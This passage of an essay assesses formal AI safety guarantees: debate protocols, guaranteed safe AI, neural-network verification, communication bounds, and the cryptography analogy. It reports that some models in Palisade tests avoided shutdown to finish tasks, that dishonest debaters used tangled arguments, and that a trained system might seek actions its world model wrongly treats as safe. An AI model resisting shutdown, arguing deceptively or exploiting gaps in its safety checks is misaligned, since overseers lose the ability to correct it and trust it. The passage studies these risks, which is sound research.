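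Irving and his co-authors showed that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes.

In the formal model of debate, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always knows which half of an argument is false. Beth Barnes, Christiano and others held trial debates between people and reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could use an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knew it contained a mistake but could not find it.

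Factoring shows how this can happen. A computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding a factor. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can split the possible factors into two ranges and say that neither contains an actual factor. The honest debater knows at least one of these statements is false, but may have no practical way to tell which.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a debate protocol that accounts for the debaters' computing power. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other estimates the probability that each is true, and does not have to find the flaw in the prover's argument. The prover has to show that particular estimates are wrong, so it gains nothing from a flaw that neither system can find. The three proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as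 its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates barely change the conclusion.

Many long arguments are not stable. If a conclusion depends on a million independent steps, each with a 99.9999% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being right. If each step instead has a 99.99999% chance, the conclusion's chance rises to 90%.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested simpler debates between language models in 2024, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. People who judged a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. Debaters could support their answers with quotations from the story, so the experiment is weak evidence about complicated technical arguments.

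### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or probability bound others can check.

Any such guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is below one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The guarantee then limits the overall risk only to about 1%.

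Later that year Andrew Dickson raised much the same objection as James Fetzer had in 1988, that a proof can't settle a physical question. In Dickson's view, the most serious threats involve things nobody can model well enough, such as the effect of a new DNA sequence on the human body. People also can't measure the world accurately enough to set a model's starting conditions, and someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware to make sure it still matched the proof.

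Supporters, including Dalrymple's co-authors Omohundro and Nora Ammann, replied that engineers do not need a complete model of the world. They can choose designs that are easy to analyse, make cautious assumptions and include their uncertainty in the model. This answer is convincing for a limited job such as balancing an electricity grid, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask for almost anything.

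Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification, thinks that proofs about the learned network itself take too much work. In many networks, each unit either passes a signal on or blocks it, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size by ruling out most combinations early. But large language models have far more units, and nobody has a formal specification of honesty to check them against.

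AI systems that write proofs can make verification less work, but they don't solve the problem of deciding what to prove. They are more useful for checking the programs a network writes, or the software that limits what it can do, than for checking the network itself, because people can specify those programs more precisely.

Aran Nayebi's 2025 lower bounds apply to a model of alignment in which a group of people and AI systems try to reach approximate agreement about many objectives. In the worst case, the amount they must communicate grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives, and it also grows with the size of the group. More computing power doesn't reduce this amount. Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode all human values, and that people should agree on a smaller set of priorities.

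This is an impossibility result, so Nayebi proposes changing the problem to avoid it. The bound also relies on specially constructed cases, whereas real people agree about a great deal before they start, and language models learn much of that agreement from text.

Nayebi's related result about sampling is easier to apply. If one situation in a million is disastrous, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most.

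### Whether cryptography's record carries over

Supporters of formal guarantees often point to cryptography, where pursuing rigorous proofs led to better designs even though the proofs had gaps. RSA depends on the unproved assumption that factoring is hard, so it seems unfair to demand complete certainty from AI safety. In both debate and SSH, a formal result failed to cover a realistic condition, and theorists then added that condition to their model.

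The main difference is that cryptographers design a cipher to fit a definition. They choose each operation and can change any that gets in the way of the proof. AI developers choose a training procedure, which produces billions of numbers that nobody picked individually, and the next training run produces different ones. Cryptographers also have a short definition of success, such as that an attacker cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, while alignment researchers have no comparable definition of "does what people want".

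The analogy works better for the parts of an AI system that people design, such as a program that controls which commands a model may run. The record of verified software is encouraging for these parts, though it includes failures outside what was verified.

### The five tests applied

| Model | Mechanism in real systems | Weaker assumptions | Pressure towards the bad case | Intermediate test | Size |
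|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking theorem | Some models avoid shutdown to finish a task | The 2022 version needs no optimal policy | Yes, if training rewards finishing tasks | 88–95% for three models at Palisade, but 0–5% in *SysAdmin* | A share of reward functions, not of trained systems |
| Off-switch game | Not shown | Fails with a faulty reward function or prior | Yes, if a system is too confident | Models obeyed clear orders, perhaps for other reasons | Yes, if the robot's beliefs are right |
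| Debate | People did use tangled arguments | The 2025 version limits computing power but requires stability | Yes, since a dishonest debater wants to win | Good results on short stories | No error rate for hard questions |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Depends on the world model | Can allow for uncertainty | Yes, if a system finds what the world model omits | Small networks only | Yes, relative to the world model |
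| Nayebi's bounds | Random tests do miss rare cases | The communication bound is for the worst case | Yes, if optimization finds the rare cases | None | A minimum amount of communication |

Omohundro's informal argument has held up better than Turner's theorem. He gave a reason AI systems would avoid shutdown 17 years before Palisade's tests, in which some models avoided it for roughly that reason. The tests used a contrived setting, so they do not yet show that he anticipated a failure in a system people rely on. Turner's theorem mainly added a count of reward functions, which is the part of it least connected to training.

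The test about pressure matters most for the two kinds of guarantee, the off-switch game and guaranteed safe AI. Unlike a bridge, which does not search for loads its designers forgot to include, a system trained to get high scores may in effect search for actions that its world model wrongly treats as safe. A more capable system would probably find more of them. In the simplest example, Carey's faulty robot, a sign error made the most harmful action look like the best one.
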